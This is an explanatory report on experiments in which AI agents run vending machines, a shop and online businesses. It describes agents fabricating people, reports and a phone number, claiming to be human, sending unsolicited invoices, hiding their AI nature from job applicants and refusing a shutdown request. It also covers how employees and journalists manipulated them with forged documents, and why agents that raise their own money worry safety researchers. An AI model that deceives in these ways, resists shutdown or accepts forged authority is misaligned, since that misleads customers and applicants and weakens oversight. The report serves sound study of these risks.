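# AI agents that try to earn money in the real world: shops, charity drives, online businesses and what they show

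## What counts as acquiring resources, and how the experiments measure it

Since 2025, a few companies and research groups have given AI models real money and told them to earn more. The models have run office vending machines, a shop, a café, charity drives and online businesses. These trials test how far skill at well-defined work, such as programming, carries over to acquiring money, customers, accounts and services in a setting nobody controls.

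On November 30, 2026, Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models by letting them run businesses, launched fifteen online ventures. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon ran five each. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports that each venture began with $1,000, a bank account, card payments, web hosting, a browser and email, and that the models were told to make a profit. Models of this class often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled engineer a day or more, but all fifteen ventures lost money, from $18 to $503, according to the results page of Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*.

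### Agents, tasks and field experiments

An *AI agent* is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. In the simplest version, which Backlund and Petersson (2025) describe in *Vending-Bench*, the model calls a tool, such as email or a search engine, gets the result back as input, and chooses its next call based on the goal. *Scaffolding* is the software, prompts, memory and tools around the model. Scaffolding matters a good deal in running a business, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once (its *context window*) and weeks of trading produce far more than that. The agent loses access to older events unless it saves them in notes.

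A *bounded task* has a stated goal, the materials needed to reach it and a clear test of success. A typical example is repairing a program until its tests pass. Researchers usually measure skill at such tasks by *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes at a given success rate, typically 50%. Length here means how long a skilled person would need. The research organisation METR publishes the best-known graph of time horizons. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) warn that scores on bounded tasks can overstate or understate a model's ability. Scores can be inflated because a task defined precisely enough to grade automatically can also be trained for. They can be too low because a capable agent may fail when it meets a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep bots out) or a limit on how often it may call a service.

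A *field experiment* takes place in the real world, with real money and people whose behavior the experimenters do not script. Some field experiments are partly simulated. In the office shop that Anthropic set up with Andon Labs, the customers were real, but the agent's email tool could not send real email, and Andon Labs played the wholesaler.

*Resource acquisition* means obtaining money, goods, accounts, services or people's labour that the agent did not start with. Starting capital and bank accounts opened by the experimenters do not count, but unpaid labour does. In Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, for example, an agent named Saul had 24 hours to grow an existing iPhone app. A bot check kept it off a forum for patients with irritable bowel syndrome, so it emailed the forum's founder and asked him to post its message, and he agreed. Saul brought in no new revenue that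 day, but it obtained a stranger's help and access to an audience.

### The skills that earning money combines

An agent running a business needs at least seven skills: choosing what to offer, finding customers, setting prices, buying what the business needs, keeping records, resisting bad deals and knowing when to stop. Backlund and Petersson built their simulated vending machine around a shorter list of such skills. They described each one as very simple, but keeping them all going for months was difficult.

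The writer of a bounded task has already done much of this work. The task statement specifies what to make. A grader accepts any correct answer, so the model doesn't have to find customers or set prices. The files and software are usually in place, so it has little to buy. The task also has a clear end, when the tests pass or the time runs out. The model still has to keep records on longer jobs, but it hardly ever has to avoid bad deals, since no one in a code repository is trying to get its money.

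An experiment by Kapoor and colleagues falls between the two kinds of work. They had an agent build a simple breathing-exercise app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent wrote the app, posted a privacy policy, filled in Apple's forms and submitted everything in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. The task required much more than programming, since the app also had to pass a review the agent did not control. But the researchers had supplied the computer and the email, code-hosting and developer accounts, and they counted publication as success, whether or not anyone downloaded or paid for the app.

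This design left out finding customers, and Saul's day shows how much can depend on it. The agent correctly identified several improvements to the app's code but reasoned that its time was better spent on growth. It then spent most of the day looking for a way to reach people. It could not post on Reddit or Product Hunt, and login errors delayed its advertising on Apple's and Meta's platforms. Bottleneck Labs later gave seven models 72 hours each to start businesses of their own. *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) reports 2,797 emails sent, 11 authentic visitors and no users.

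Agents that keep poor records can repeat bad deals. In *YC-Bench* (2026), a simulated startup in which some clients are out to harm the company, the model sees only the last 20 turns of its own history, so an agent that does not write down which clients cheated it repeats the same costly mistake. Other deals are obviously bad when the agent makes them. Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) describes a vending agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 that sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, and then let the customer pay the $1,000 out of the credit.

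Whether an agent knows when to stop is harder to judge from outside, because one that stops early can look either prudent or idle. Almost all of the seven Bottleneck Labs agents chose to sleep for most of their 72 hours, one of them for more than 40 hours at a stretch. Unlike a paused programming task, a shop keeps changing while the agent is away. In *StoreBench* (2026), a simulation of an online clothing store, demand arrives whether or not the agent is ready, and information goes out of date.

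### Revenue, operating result and inference cost

The financial success of a run can be measured in three ways, which can lead to different conclusions. *Revenue* is what customers paid. The *operating result* is revenue minus what the agent spent on goods, advertising, fees and, where the experimenters count them, wages and rent. The *result after inference cost* also subtracts the cost of running the model, which the experimenters normally pay and many published figures leave out.

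| Run | Revenue | Operating result | Inference cost | Result after inference cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck Labs, seven agents | $0 | −$360 | about $2,800 | about −$3,160 |
| Andon Labs, Claude Fable 5.2 (five businesses) | $698 | −$1,013 | unpublished | below −$1,013 |
| Andon Labs, GPT-6.2 Astra (five businesses) | $0 | −$447 | unpublished | below −$447 |
| Andon Labs, Gemini 4 Neon (five businesses) | $128 | −$1,282 | unpublished | below −$1,282 |

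Andon Labs ranked the three models by average profit, which measures whether the business was worth running. Astra came first, although it did the least and sold nothing. Fable made 11 of the 12 sales but came second because it spent heavily on advertising. Revenue is a better measure of whether a model can find strangers willing to pay, and Fable's was by far the highest.

For the seven Bottleneck Labs agents, inference cost nearly eight times as much as everything they bought. Agents are expensive to run partly because waiting costs money. The App Store agent used $25 of computing to build and submit its app and about $975 to keep checking whether Apple had replied. Partway through, without prompting, it handed the checks to cheaper helper agents, and the running cost fell from $35 an hour to $3. So inference cost depends a lot on scaffolding, and a heavy loss on this measure may be weak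 evidence about the business idea. Reported losses can also mix the measures. Bottleneck Labs reported that Saul lost $447, although Saul's cash fell by only $99.50. The other $347.50 is most likely the cost of inference, since the run consumed more than 320 million tokens (word fragments) of input.

Even a revenue figure can mislead, because it doesn't show how the agent got the money. Bottleneck Labs left out $5 that an agent running on Grok 4.5 had paid itself. Saul spent $99.50 on a campaign of fifty app testers, set up to give the testers an incentive to buy the app. Another agent, running on Alibaba's Qwen 3.8, sent strangers 50 invoices totalling $12,350 for work they had not ordered. Bottleneck Labs voided them all, but if a few recipients had paid first, the agent's revenue would have risen.

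### Why human intervention belongs beside the money

*Human intervention* covers any decision, rescue, permission or work that people provide during a run. By August 2025 Andon Labs had seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies, with total sales above $14,000. The company reported that no agent made a meaningful profit "despite regular intervention" from its staff. Staff found that reminding an agent of its profit goal helped keep it on course.

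A single reminder can greatly affect an agent's results without appearing in its final accounts, as happened with the agent that sold the store credit. At the time, it was running a promotion in which everything cost $1, and it accepted an order for a Tesla Cybertruck at that price. When someone asked whether the promotion was financially viable, the agent worked out that it owed goods costing about $493,000 against $40 of revenue, asked Andon Labs for guidance and cancelled orders.

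Kapoor and colleagues recommend that experimenters record when, why and how people intervene, and they did so in their own run. It needed five interventions. Four were due to Apple's policies or a software crash, and only one, for lost credentials, reflected a weakness of the agent. The researchers favour helping an agent past obstacles unrelated to the skill being tested, because their method aims to find the most an agent can do. That reasoning is sound for app-building but applies less well to earning money. A login check or an identity form is incidental to whether an agent can write an app, but getting through one is part of gathering resources. An experiment on gathering resources should therefore measure that step, and a person who fills in the form has done part of the task for the agent.

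A low count of interventions is not always a good sign. When Apple's form required a phone number, the App Store agent invented one instead of asking, although it had asked for help with the credentials. The researchers had told the agent that they would judge it on avoidable requests for human input, and they suspect that this encouraged it to invent the number. A count of interventions also leaves out preparation. Setting up the computer and accounts for that run took about eight hours of people's time.

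### Why AI risk researchers study this

Whoever pays for the computers that run an agent's language model, such as a company or a researcher, can stop the agent by stopping the payments. An agent whose revenue covered both its purchases and its own inference could, in principle, rent computers and hire people without asking anyone, so people would have less control over it. Of the three measures, the result after inference cost is the most relevant to this worry, but experimenters publish it least often.

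Anthropic ran its shop experiment partly for safety reasons. *Project Vend* describes an AI that could improve itself and earn money without human intervention as "a striking new actor in economic and political life". Anthropic was concerned that criminals could use money-making agents to finance their activities in the near term, and that more autonomous AI systems might later have reasons of their own to acquire resources without oversight. It also wanted to know how useful its models are for work that goes on for days or weeks. Backlund and Petersson give a similar safety reason for their work, calling the acquisition of capital "a necessity in many hypothetical dangerous AI scenarios". They concede that developers could train models to do well on such tests and so create the ability the tests are meant to detect.

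The experiments give much more evidence about whether agents can earn money than about whether they are inclined to use it against people's wishes. Andon Labs reported in 2025 that its vending agents often tried to expand into new markets, as any business might, but that it had seen none refuse maintenance or shutdown. Staff watched those agents closely, reading almost every customer conversation.

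### HustleGPT, 2023

People tried using AI models to earn money before the models could act on their own. On March 15, 2023, the day after OpenAI unveiled GPT-4, the designer Jackson Greathouse Fall told the model that it was "HustleGPT, an entrepreneurial AI". Fortune (2023) reported that the prompt gave it $100, told it only to turn that into as much money as possible, and made Fall its link to the physical world. The rules excluded anything illegal and, according to The Hustle's *What happened with HustleGPT*, manual labour.

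GPT-4 proposed a website that would recommend environmentally friendly products and earn commission on purchases. It named the site Green Gadget Guru, wrote a prompt for the logo and told Fall to spend $40 on advertising. Fall did everything else, including paying $8.16 for the domain and $29 for hosting. He also posted daily updates on Twitter, where his following grew from under 4,000 to more than 96,000 within weeks. In Mercury's *How to use AI to bootstrap* (2023), he described himself as the machine's "servant".

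Strangers then offered to invest, and GPT-4 decided which offers to accept. Mercury, which interviewed Fall, reports that the investments totaled $1,378.84, all raised in one day, while The Hustle repeats a figure of about $7,800. Revenue was $130, which leaves a paper profit of about $53 after the first day's spending of $77.16, ignoring Fall's time and any later costs. But most of the $130 came from promoted tweets about the project, and none from sales. The money depended on Fall's audience, which the stunt had created. By mid-April he had moved on to other work, leaving a website with one blog post and placeholder text. Thousands of people joined two online communities to try the same thing.

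In the experiments since 2025, the model takes the actions itself. The seven Bottleneck Labs agents had their own email addresses, bank accounts and payment systems. They made 27,053 tool calls in total, and the company published the full logs, whereas the only record of HustleGPT is what Fall chose to post. People still take part in the newer runs as customers, paid or volunteer helpers, and monitors who can halt an agent. Bottleneck Labs halted the Qwen agent after strangers began writing in about its spam.

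## Project Vend: Claude keeps shop for Anthropic staff and for journalists

Project Vend, the office shop that Anthropic and Andon Labs set up in early 2025, ran for more than a year and through several generations of Anthropic's Claude models. The companies replaced the model, added tools and rewrote the instructions, but the agent's business, selling snacks and special orders to office workers, stayed much the same. The project therefore gives some idea of how much an agent's trading improves with better models and scaffolding. However, Anthropic published few dollar totals, and people delivered goods, filled shelves and sorted out problems throughout.

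### What the agent knew about its shop

In the first phase, which lasted about a month, the shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran it, and staff called the agent Claudius. Anthropic published part of its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any conversation. In the prompt, Anthropic told the model that it owned a vending machine and should make profits by stocking popular products from wholesalers. It had a starting balance and would go bankrupt if the balance fell below $0. Each slot held about ten of a product and the storeroom about thirty, so the agent should not order much more than that. People at Andon Labs would restock or inspect the machine for an hourly fee and answer questions for free. Anthropic also told the agent that it could go beyond ordinary office snacks.

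The agent had a web search tool, an email tool and a notebook for things like balances and cash-flow projections. It could change the prices on the iPad, and customers could write to it on Slack, the workplace chat service.

Some of the agent's information was false. The wholesalers it emailed were Andon Labs staff, and it talked to customers over Slack, although its instructions described email. Having staff act as wholesalers made supply unusually easy, because the agent never had to persuade an unknown company to open an account, answer a message or deliver on time. It also had ready customers in the office. The agent still had to choose stock, set prices and deal with the people who wrote to it.

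Andon Labs built the first version in about three days, its founders Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson say in Latent Space's *Reality*, a podcast interview. They took the code for their simulated vending machine and replaced the simulated sales with real ones. They expected the agent to study which snacks sold and adjust its stock, but Anthropic's employees used Slack to order strange things, and the agent got them.

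### A month of trading at a loss

The agent was good at finding products. When an employee asked for Chocomel, a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, it quickly found two sellers of Dutch goods. When another employee suggested taking pre-orders for unusual items, it announced a "Custom Concierge" service. Employees immediately tried ordering sensitive items and asking for dangerous instructions, and the agent refused.

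The agent priced goods poorly. One customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online in the United States. The agent replied that it would keep the request in mind, and passed up about $85. It charged $3.00 for Coke Zero next to a staff fridge that held the same drink for free, and kept the price after a customer pointed this out. It raised a price because of high demand only once, when a citrus fruit went from $2.50 to $2.95.

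Buying metal cubes caused the steepest drop in the shop's net worth. An employee had jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal, and others started ordering metal cubes too. The agent quoted prices without finding out what the cubes cost, bought a lot of them and sold them for less than it had paid. Anthropic published a chart of the shop's net worth but did not state the total loss, which the news site ITC.ua put at about $200.

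Customers also talked the agent out of money. It handed out discount codes on request, let people use them to reduce prices it had already quoted, and gave away items from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that stress-tests its models, later told CBS News that a colleague had tricked the agent out of $200 by saying it had already promised a discount. For a time, the agent told customers to pay into a Venmo account that it had made up.

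Correcting the agent had no lasting effect. It offered Anthropic employees 25% off, and one asked whether that made sense when employees were 99% of its customers. The agent called this an excellent point. After more discussion it announced that it would simplify its prices and drop discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. Petersson has said that the early vending agents also did not understand how close they were to bankruptcy and kept buying, according to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*.

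Anthropic thought many of the mistakes very likely came from a lack of scaffolding, since the agent needed more careful prompts and better business tools and had trouble learning and remembering. The company also speculated that training as a helpful assistant had made the model far too willing to grant customers' requests. That would explain the discounts and giveaways, but it explains the Irn-Bru reply less well, since an eager assistant would have bought the drink to please the customer and made $85 in the process. Backlund and Petersson had wanted the agent to act like a shopkeeper who hears a request and waits to see whether several other people want the same thing. The reply about Irn-Bru follows that policy, but the agent applied it to an offer of more than six times the retail price. The arithmetic was easy, but the agent failed to treat a message in a chat channel as a chance to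 make money.

### The claim to be human

On the afternoon of March 31, 2025, the agent described a conversation about restocking with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs, though no such person existed. When a real Andon Labs employee pointed this out, the agent threatened to find another restocking service. That night, it claimed to have visited 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in *The Simpsons*, to sign its contract with Andon Labs.

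The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees pointed out that a language model cannot wear clothes or carry things, and the agent then tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security staff. It eventually worked out that it was April 1. Its notes described a meeting with security that never took place, in which someone supposedly told it that, as an April Fool's joke, it had been modified to believe it was a person. It gave employees this explanation and went back to running the shop.

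Anthropic does not know what caused this or why it ended. It notes that the agent had come across some of the deceptions in its setup, such as the use of Slack in place of email. A single episode is little evidence of how often an agent will fail this way. But in a business with outside suppliers, a day of such behavior could have cost more than any discount, because the agent promised deliveries it could not make and threatened to drop the only people who could restock its fridge.

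### The same faults in other companies' models

Project Vend's first phase tested one model in one office. The agents in Andon Labs' seven office machines ran on six different models and dealt with more than 500 users, but as of August 2025 the machines had made no meaningful profit. Andon Labs reported that all the agents were very sycophantic, meaning that they tried to please whoever was talking to them even when it hurt the business. They gave discounts against explicit instructions and quoted prices that were too optimistic. One set up a board of directors and made a customer its chairman. Models from OpenAI behaved much like Claude, so the problem was not specific to Anthropic's training.

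The agents also invented things to satisfy people. One running on OpenAI's GPT-5 said it filled Amazon shopping carts with a script that did not in fact exist, and when an Andon Labs employee doubted this, it supplied the script's name and inputs. An agent on a smaller OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b, told a customer that a four-person team set its prices, and made up four names when asked who they were. It also produced a monthly safety inspection report, with findings and dates, for an inspection that had never happened. Andon Labs wrote that practically all the deception it found was of this kind.

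People caught some of the most expensive mistakes before any money moved. When a customer who pretended to have a $1 million budget asked one agent to find new language-processing algorithms, the agent drafted an email to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology about licensing some, but a human reviewer stopped it. Other people copied an Andon Labs employee's Slack profile and persuaded an agent to sell MacBooks for $5 each. No order went out, because a person had to approve every purchase. Andon Labs blamed its own software, which had identified Slack users to the agent only by name.

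The agents' results would have been worse without those checks, but their customers were also unusually hostile. Andon Labs placed its machines at AI and technology companies partly because people there enjoy trying to fool a model, and at each location people tried several times on most days. The agents would probably have lost less money in an ordinary office.

### Phase two: new models, tools and colleagues

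In December 2025 Anthropic described a second phase, in which Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5 replaced the original model. Anthropic rewrote the agent's instructions and gave it new tools, but did not train a model for shopkeeping or add new defenses against manipulation. The business, which the agent named "Vendings and Stuff", grew to two machines in San Francisco and one each in New York and London.

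Several of the new tools supplied information that the agent had lacked when it made its worst decisions:

- The inventory system now always showed what the shop had paid for each item, so the agent could see when a price was below cost.
- A customer relationship management system, the kind of database that sales departments use, kept track of customers, suppliers, orders and deliveries.
- A web browser let the agent check prices and delivery times on sellers' own sites and compare suppliers, where before it had only been able to search.
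- Payment links let it collect money before it ordered a special item, which reduced the risk that a customer would not pay.

It could also set itself reminders and create feedback forms, but it still could not pay for anything. Anthropic withheld that ability so that it would have to ask a person before every purchase.

Anthropic did not measure what each tool contributed, but it singled out a change in procedure as one of the most effective. In phase one, when someone asked for a new product, the agent immediately offered a low price and an early delivery date. The new instructions made it look up both before replying. Prices rose and delivery estimates got longer, but both were more realistic. Not all customers liked the result. CBS News saw a message from an employee asking why 120 grams of Swedish Fish, a candy, had cost $15.

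Anthropic compared the procedure to the checklists that help a workplace remember past mistakes. It probably also helped because an agent that has already looked up the cost of a tungsten cube can refer to that number when a customer bargains, so its price depends less on how well it resists pressure. The procedure also turned part of an open-ended job into a bounded task of finding the cost and delivery time before quoting a price. People at Anthropic had worked out that this step was missing and wrote it into the prompt. The agent itself did not reliably learn from its month of losses in phase one.

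### A chief executive that said yes

Anthropic and Andon Labs also gave Claudius a manager, a second agent called Seymour Cash. They told the manager to put profit first, and it set targets such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sales at a loss. Claudius had to report to it in a separate Slack channel. In one message the manager praised a day's revenue of $408.75, ruled out margins under 50%, and told Claudius to "build the empire". In the same message it set a revenue target of $15,000 for the quarter, of which the shop had taken $2,649.20, and gave the remaining gap as $12,287.25, about $64 too low.

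After Seymour Cash arrived as manager, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Seymour Cash refused more than 100 of Claudius's requests to treat a customer leniently and approved about eight times as many. A full refund gives up four times as much as a 25% discount, so the shop may have lost more through the added refunds and credits than it saved by cutting discounts and free items. Anthropic didn't publish the dollar amounts needed to check this. It thought the shop may have started to make money despite Seymour Cash.

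The founders of Andon Labs said on Latent Space that Seymour Cash, the manager, gradually gave in to Claudius. Claudius would explain that a customer was in a difficult situation, Seymour Cash would agree to an exception, and after enough messages the two held the same view. Petersson guesses that both were still helpful assistants despite their prompts. As the two agents talked for hours, their messages filled the context window and displaced information about the business. Anthropic similarly noted that both agents ran on the same underlying model, so the manager shared the blind spots it was supposed to correct.

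When left alone overnight, the agents sometimes stopped discussing business, and staff arrived in the morning to find hours of messages about "eternal transcendence". Firmer prompts eventually stopped these conversations. Andon Labs had reported a related problem in August, when a chief executive agent could not get an answer from staff about refunds. After half an hour it was writing in capital letters about a nuclear payment apocalypse, and it filled its records with useless notes and tasks.

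Another new agent, Clothius, did better. It designed and ordered T-shirts, hats and other branded goods, many of which sold at a decent profit, although it sold some hats very cheaply for reasons Anthropic could not explain. Its most popular custom product was a stress ball. Clothius also made money on some of the tungsten cubes, helped by a laser etching machine that Andon Labs bought to add logos in-house. Anthropic thinks Clothius succeeded partly because its job was clearly separate from Claudius's, which let Claudius concentrate on food and drink.

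Andon Labs also split up Claudius's work. In phase one, a single agent had to switch between perhaps ten Slack conversations, each about a different order. In the new version, several copies worked in parallel, each with the history of its own conversation and some shared memory, so customers still seemed to be dealing with one shopkeeper.

Anthropic reported that weeks with a negative profit margin were "largely eliminated" across all locations combined as the phase went on. It showed this in a chart but did not give total revenue or profit, or say whether the margin included staff time or inference cost. It also joked that the business was expanding abroad although it could not yet reliably make a profit on even its most popular items.

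The improvement looks real, but its causes are hard to separate because the model, the tools, the prompts and the number of machines all changed during the same months. Anthropic also says that employees had grown tired of pressing for deals, which would have raised profits even if the agent had not changed.

### Onion contracts and a security guard at $10 an hour

The phase two agents now did fairly well with ordinary customers, but they were still easy to lead into trouble. A product engineer asked whether the shop would agree in advance on a price for a large quantity of onions in January. Seymour Cash called the idea brilliant and drew up terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound. The engineer would buy the onions himself in January, and the two sides would settle the difference between the market price and $0.65. The shop had no use for onions, and it would have owed him $60 if the price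 had risen to $0.80.

Such a contract is also illegal in the United States under the Onion Futures Act of 1958. Both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them about the law. Seymour Cash then apologized and cancelled the plan.

The agent made a different kind of mistake when an employee reported that several people had taken items from the fridge without paying. It asked which items were missing so that it could message the thieves and demand payment, although it had no way of knowing who they were. It then tried to recruit the employee as its security officer for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. It had not checked whether it was allowed to hire anyone or whether the wage was legal. When someone pointed out that it had no authority to hire, it answered that its chief executive would have to approve the offer anyway. Andon Labs later gave agents a shop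 and a café to run and made hiring part of the job.

According to Petersson, during the vote to choose a name for the chief executive, one employee convinced Claudius that he was speaking with Tim Cook, then head of Apple, and that every Apple employee supported his suggestion, which then received about 164,000 votes. Another persuaded it that the vote was about who should be chief executive, and Claudius announced that a human employee named Mihir had won the job. The people running the project had to take the post back. Employees also tried to buy gold bars from the shop below the market price.

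In all of these cases the agent accepted a claim that it could have checked or should have doubted. Anthropic concluded that the agents still needed a lot of human help, both to deliver goods and stock shelves and to get out of situations like these. It again suspected that training the models to be helpful had caused the problem, and wrote that they did business like a friend who wants to be nice. No one has tested this directly by having a model trained to do business run the same shop.

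### Three weeks in a newsroom

By late 2025 Anthropic's employees had mostly stopped attacking the shop, so the company looked for new people to attack it. In mid-November it gave journalists at The Wall Street Journal a machine for about three weeks. Joanna Stern, the reporter who looked after it, describes the trial in the newspaper's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025). The machine was a cabinet with a fridge attached and a touch screen for payment. It had no locks or sensors, so Stern stocked it and logged its contents, and the agent relied on customers' honesty.

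The agent began with $1,000. The journalists first used the phase one setup with Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Stern had to approve each purchase. After about a week they got the phase two setup with Sonnet 4.5 and Seymour Cash, and the agent could place orders of up to $80 by itself.

While only a few people were in the Slack channel, the older agent said it would not order a PlayStation 5 under any circumstances, and it refused requests for cigarettes and underwear. Then Stern opened the channel to nearly 70 journalists. Katherine Long, an investigative reporter, spent hours and more than 140 messages persuading the agent that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962. In response, it announced a two-hour event at which everything would be free. Rob Barry, the paper's director of data journalism, then told it that it had broken a company rule, which he had made up, about disclosing someone's identity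 in the chat. He demanded that it stop charging for goods, and it set every price to zero.

Around the same time, the agent agreed to buy a PlayStation 5 for "marketing purposes", along with bottles of wine and a live fish, and gave them all away. Purchases in this version needed Stern's approval, so a person must have let the PlayStation order through. The giveaway shows how badly the agent could be misled, but an owner trying to protect the money could have blocked the PlayStation, the most expensive item.

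In the second setup, Seymour Cash ended the free promotion, and for a while Claudius refused price cuts and special requests. Long then returned with a forged document describing the business as a public-benefit corporation whose mission included fun for the paper's staff. She also provided minutes of a board meeting that never happened, in which the board suspended the chief executive's approval authority and stopped all for-profit sales.

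Claudius recognized the trick and warned Seymour Cash, the chief executive, that the minutes appeared to be fabricated and looked like attempted fraud. Seymour Cash told it to demand confirmation from named board members and to accept no orders until it had some. But the two agents kept discussing the question after they had answered it correctly, which led Seymour Cash to accept the board's decision and make everything free again. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the context window had filled up, which makes it easier for a model to lose track of its goals and rules. Graham added that this version of the model had fewer safeguards than the one Anthropic's customers use.

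The paper published no final accounts. Stern wrote that the business was more than $1,000 in the red after the first version's giveaways, then mentioned that the staff returned the PlayStation. That refund may explain why the headline put the loss at hundreds of dollars. The article describes the business as bankrupt.

Ordinary shops don't have customers like these, and Graham praised the journalists as very eloquent attackers. The trial shows how the agents hold up under determined manipulation, but it is little evidence of what they would earn from people who simply want a snack. It also shows that the steadier results at Anthropic depended partly on how the customers behaved. Seventy people new to the game got the agents to give away goods again within three weeks, even though the improved setup was in place for most of that time.

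### "I don't actually think humans can do much better"

In August 2025 Andon Labs said its agents were clearly not ready to manage businesses by themselves. At a conference for executives in June 2026, Petersson was much more positive about the machine at Anthropic. He said that after six months it was doing so well that it had become a bit boring, and that after a year he did not think people could do much better. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports his remarks but gives no sales or profit figures, and no results from a person running the same machine.

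Some published evidence is consistent with Petersson's statement. Anthropic's chart shows few loss-making weeks by late 2025, and the models have improved since then. On the Latent Space podcast, Backlund and Petersson said that the shop now ran on the latest Sonnet model and that Claudius had become better at avoiding prices that were too low. Seymour Cash had taken over new projects, such as a planned mystery box, while Claudius handled daily requests. The agents could also buy from Amazon through a browser. Most of the leading AI companies had their own machine by then. One of the hosts said that the shop was now profitable, but neither founder gave an amount.

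None of this compares an agent with a person. A fair comparison would need a human manager to run a similar fridge for similar customers, with the same help from Andon Labs, and both sets of accounts would have to include wages and inference costs. This test would be fairly easy to set up, and Andon Labs has the machines for it. Petersson may still be right. The business is small, its customers work a few steps away, and a person who ran it full-time would almost certainly cost more in wages than it earns. But "much better" could then mean only that nobody can make much money from an office fridge.

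The agents still coordinated imperfectly. In one recent case the founders described, Seymour Cash told Claudius not to make a purchase because Seymour Cash would handle it. Claudius had already started the checkout and did not see the message until it had finished. It then posted a cheerful report of the purchase directly below Seymour Cash's instruction.

Lichtenberg also describes a trial that Fortune's own staff ran shortly before the conference. About 25 editors and reporters dealt with Vendo, an Andon Labs agent assigned to buy supplies for attendees. They tried to break it, as the Journal's reporters had done with their shop, but had less success. Vendo refused to buy firearms, marijuana or edible insects. It also rejected a letter that one editor had forged on hotel letterhead, which named senior Fortune staff and told the agent to treat a request as official. When a staff member asked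 it to shut itself down and hand control back to a human, it refused. Andon Labs had said the year before that none of its agents had refused to be shut down, but this request came from a customer who was testing the agent. If Vendo had obeyed, it would have been as easy to sabotage as the Journal's shop.

This suggests newer agents resist forged documents better than the ones the Journal tested, although a single letter is a much weaker attack than hours of argument. Vendo was also spending a budget and did not have to earn anything. It struggled to keep records when dozens of requests came in at once, losing track of several orders and marking items as bought when they were not. It then ordered everything the night before the conference, and the goods arrived barely in time. Petersson said the agent is very good with a single task but gets overwhelmed when people ask it for a hundred things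 at once.

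## Andon Market: an AI manager opens a shop in San Francisco

In April 2026 Andon Labs gave an agent called Luna an empty shop on Union Street in Cow Hollow, a wealthy part of San Francisco, with $100,000 to spend and instructions to open a store and make a profit. This was harder than running the office vending machines, which already had customers in the building, because Luna had to find its own products, staff and customers. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that after four months the shop had made sales but no profit.

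### What the lab arranged and what the agent decided

Andon Labs signed a three-year lease and gave Luna a corporate card, a phone number, email, internet access and a view through the shop's security cameras. Luna ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and a faster, cheaper Google model handled speech, according to PYMNTS. The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) names a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8. The lab may therefore have switched by August, although Stan still named Sonnet 4.6 that month.

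Luna decided on a gift shop for "slow living" that sells books, candles, art prints, board games, stationery and clothes with the shop's moon logo. The books it chose included *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's study of the dangers of advanced AI. To buy an item, a customer picks up a corded phone and tells Luna what it is, and the sale appears on an iPad.

People and the agent divided the work roughly as follows:

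| Part of the business | What people did | What Luna did |
|---|---|---|
| Premises | Signed the lease, painted the mural | Designed the brand and decoration, hired the painters |
| Money | Supplied the budget, approved large purchases | Chose what to spend it on |
| Staff | Employed them legally and guaranteed their pay | Advertised, interviewed, selected and scheduled |
| Stock | Shelved goods and served customers | Chose products, haggled with suppliers, set prices |
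| Services | Helped with permits, built and repaired the software | Ordered internet, trash collection and an alarm system |
| Opening hours | Approved major changes | Set the hours |

The information about help with permits comes from a news report that the forum user AbouBenAdhem quoted in a thread. Luna itself described the approvals in a phone interview a few weeks after the opening, published in Sherwood News as *We interviewed the CEO of Andon Market*. Luna referred to the Andon Labs staff who oversaw it as its board.

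The board also helped manage the shop by making small corrections to Luna's decisions. Luna said that early on it had been too cautious about prices and stock, until a board member told it to do the analysis and make the decision itself. It had also kept reordering bottled water without checking whether the shop needed any. After the same person questioned this, Luna cancelled the order and offered free tap water.

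### Hiring two people

Ryan reports in *Will AI Store Managers Be Better Than Human Ones?* that within five minutes of starting up, Luna had created profiles on LinkedIn, Indeed and Craigslist, written a job description and posted the advertisements. It had also uploaded the company's articles of incorporation to prove that the business was real, which it could do quickly because Andon Labs already had them. An agent with no company behind it would probably have got stuck at that step.

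Luna turned down applicants with no retail experience, including computer science and physics students who were interested in the AI project. It interviewed others by phone and on Google Meet, with its camera off. The video interviews lasted five to fifteen minutes, and Luna did most of the talking. It offered jobs to about half of the candidates and hired two full-time workers. One, Felix Johnson, whom it found through Indeed, became the store lead.

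The advertisements did not mention that an AI ran the shop, and Luna told applicants only if they asked. It reasoned that the information would confuse people and put off good candidates before they had read about the job. When one applicant asked why the camera was off, Luna answered, "I'm an AI. I have no face." Applicants have an obvious interest in knowing who will supervise them, even if Luna was probably right that some would not have applied had they known. Andon Labs said Luna's failure to disclose this was the kind of behavior it needed to catch and build guardrails against.

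Hiring is the clearest case of resource acquisition at the shop, since Luna began with no workers and soon had two. Andon Labs was their legal employer and guaranteed their wages whatever the shop earned, so they did not have to trust an AI to pay them. The episode shows that an agent can recruit workers with a funded company behind it, but not whether people would work for an agent that had to pay them out of its own sales.

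### Mistakes around the opening

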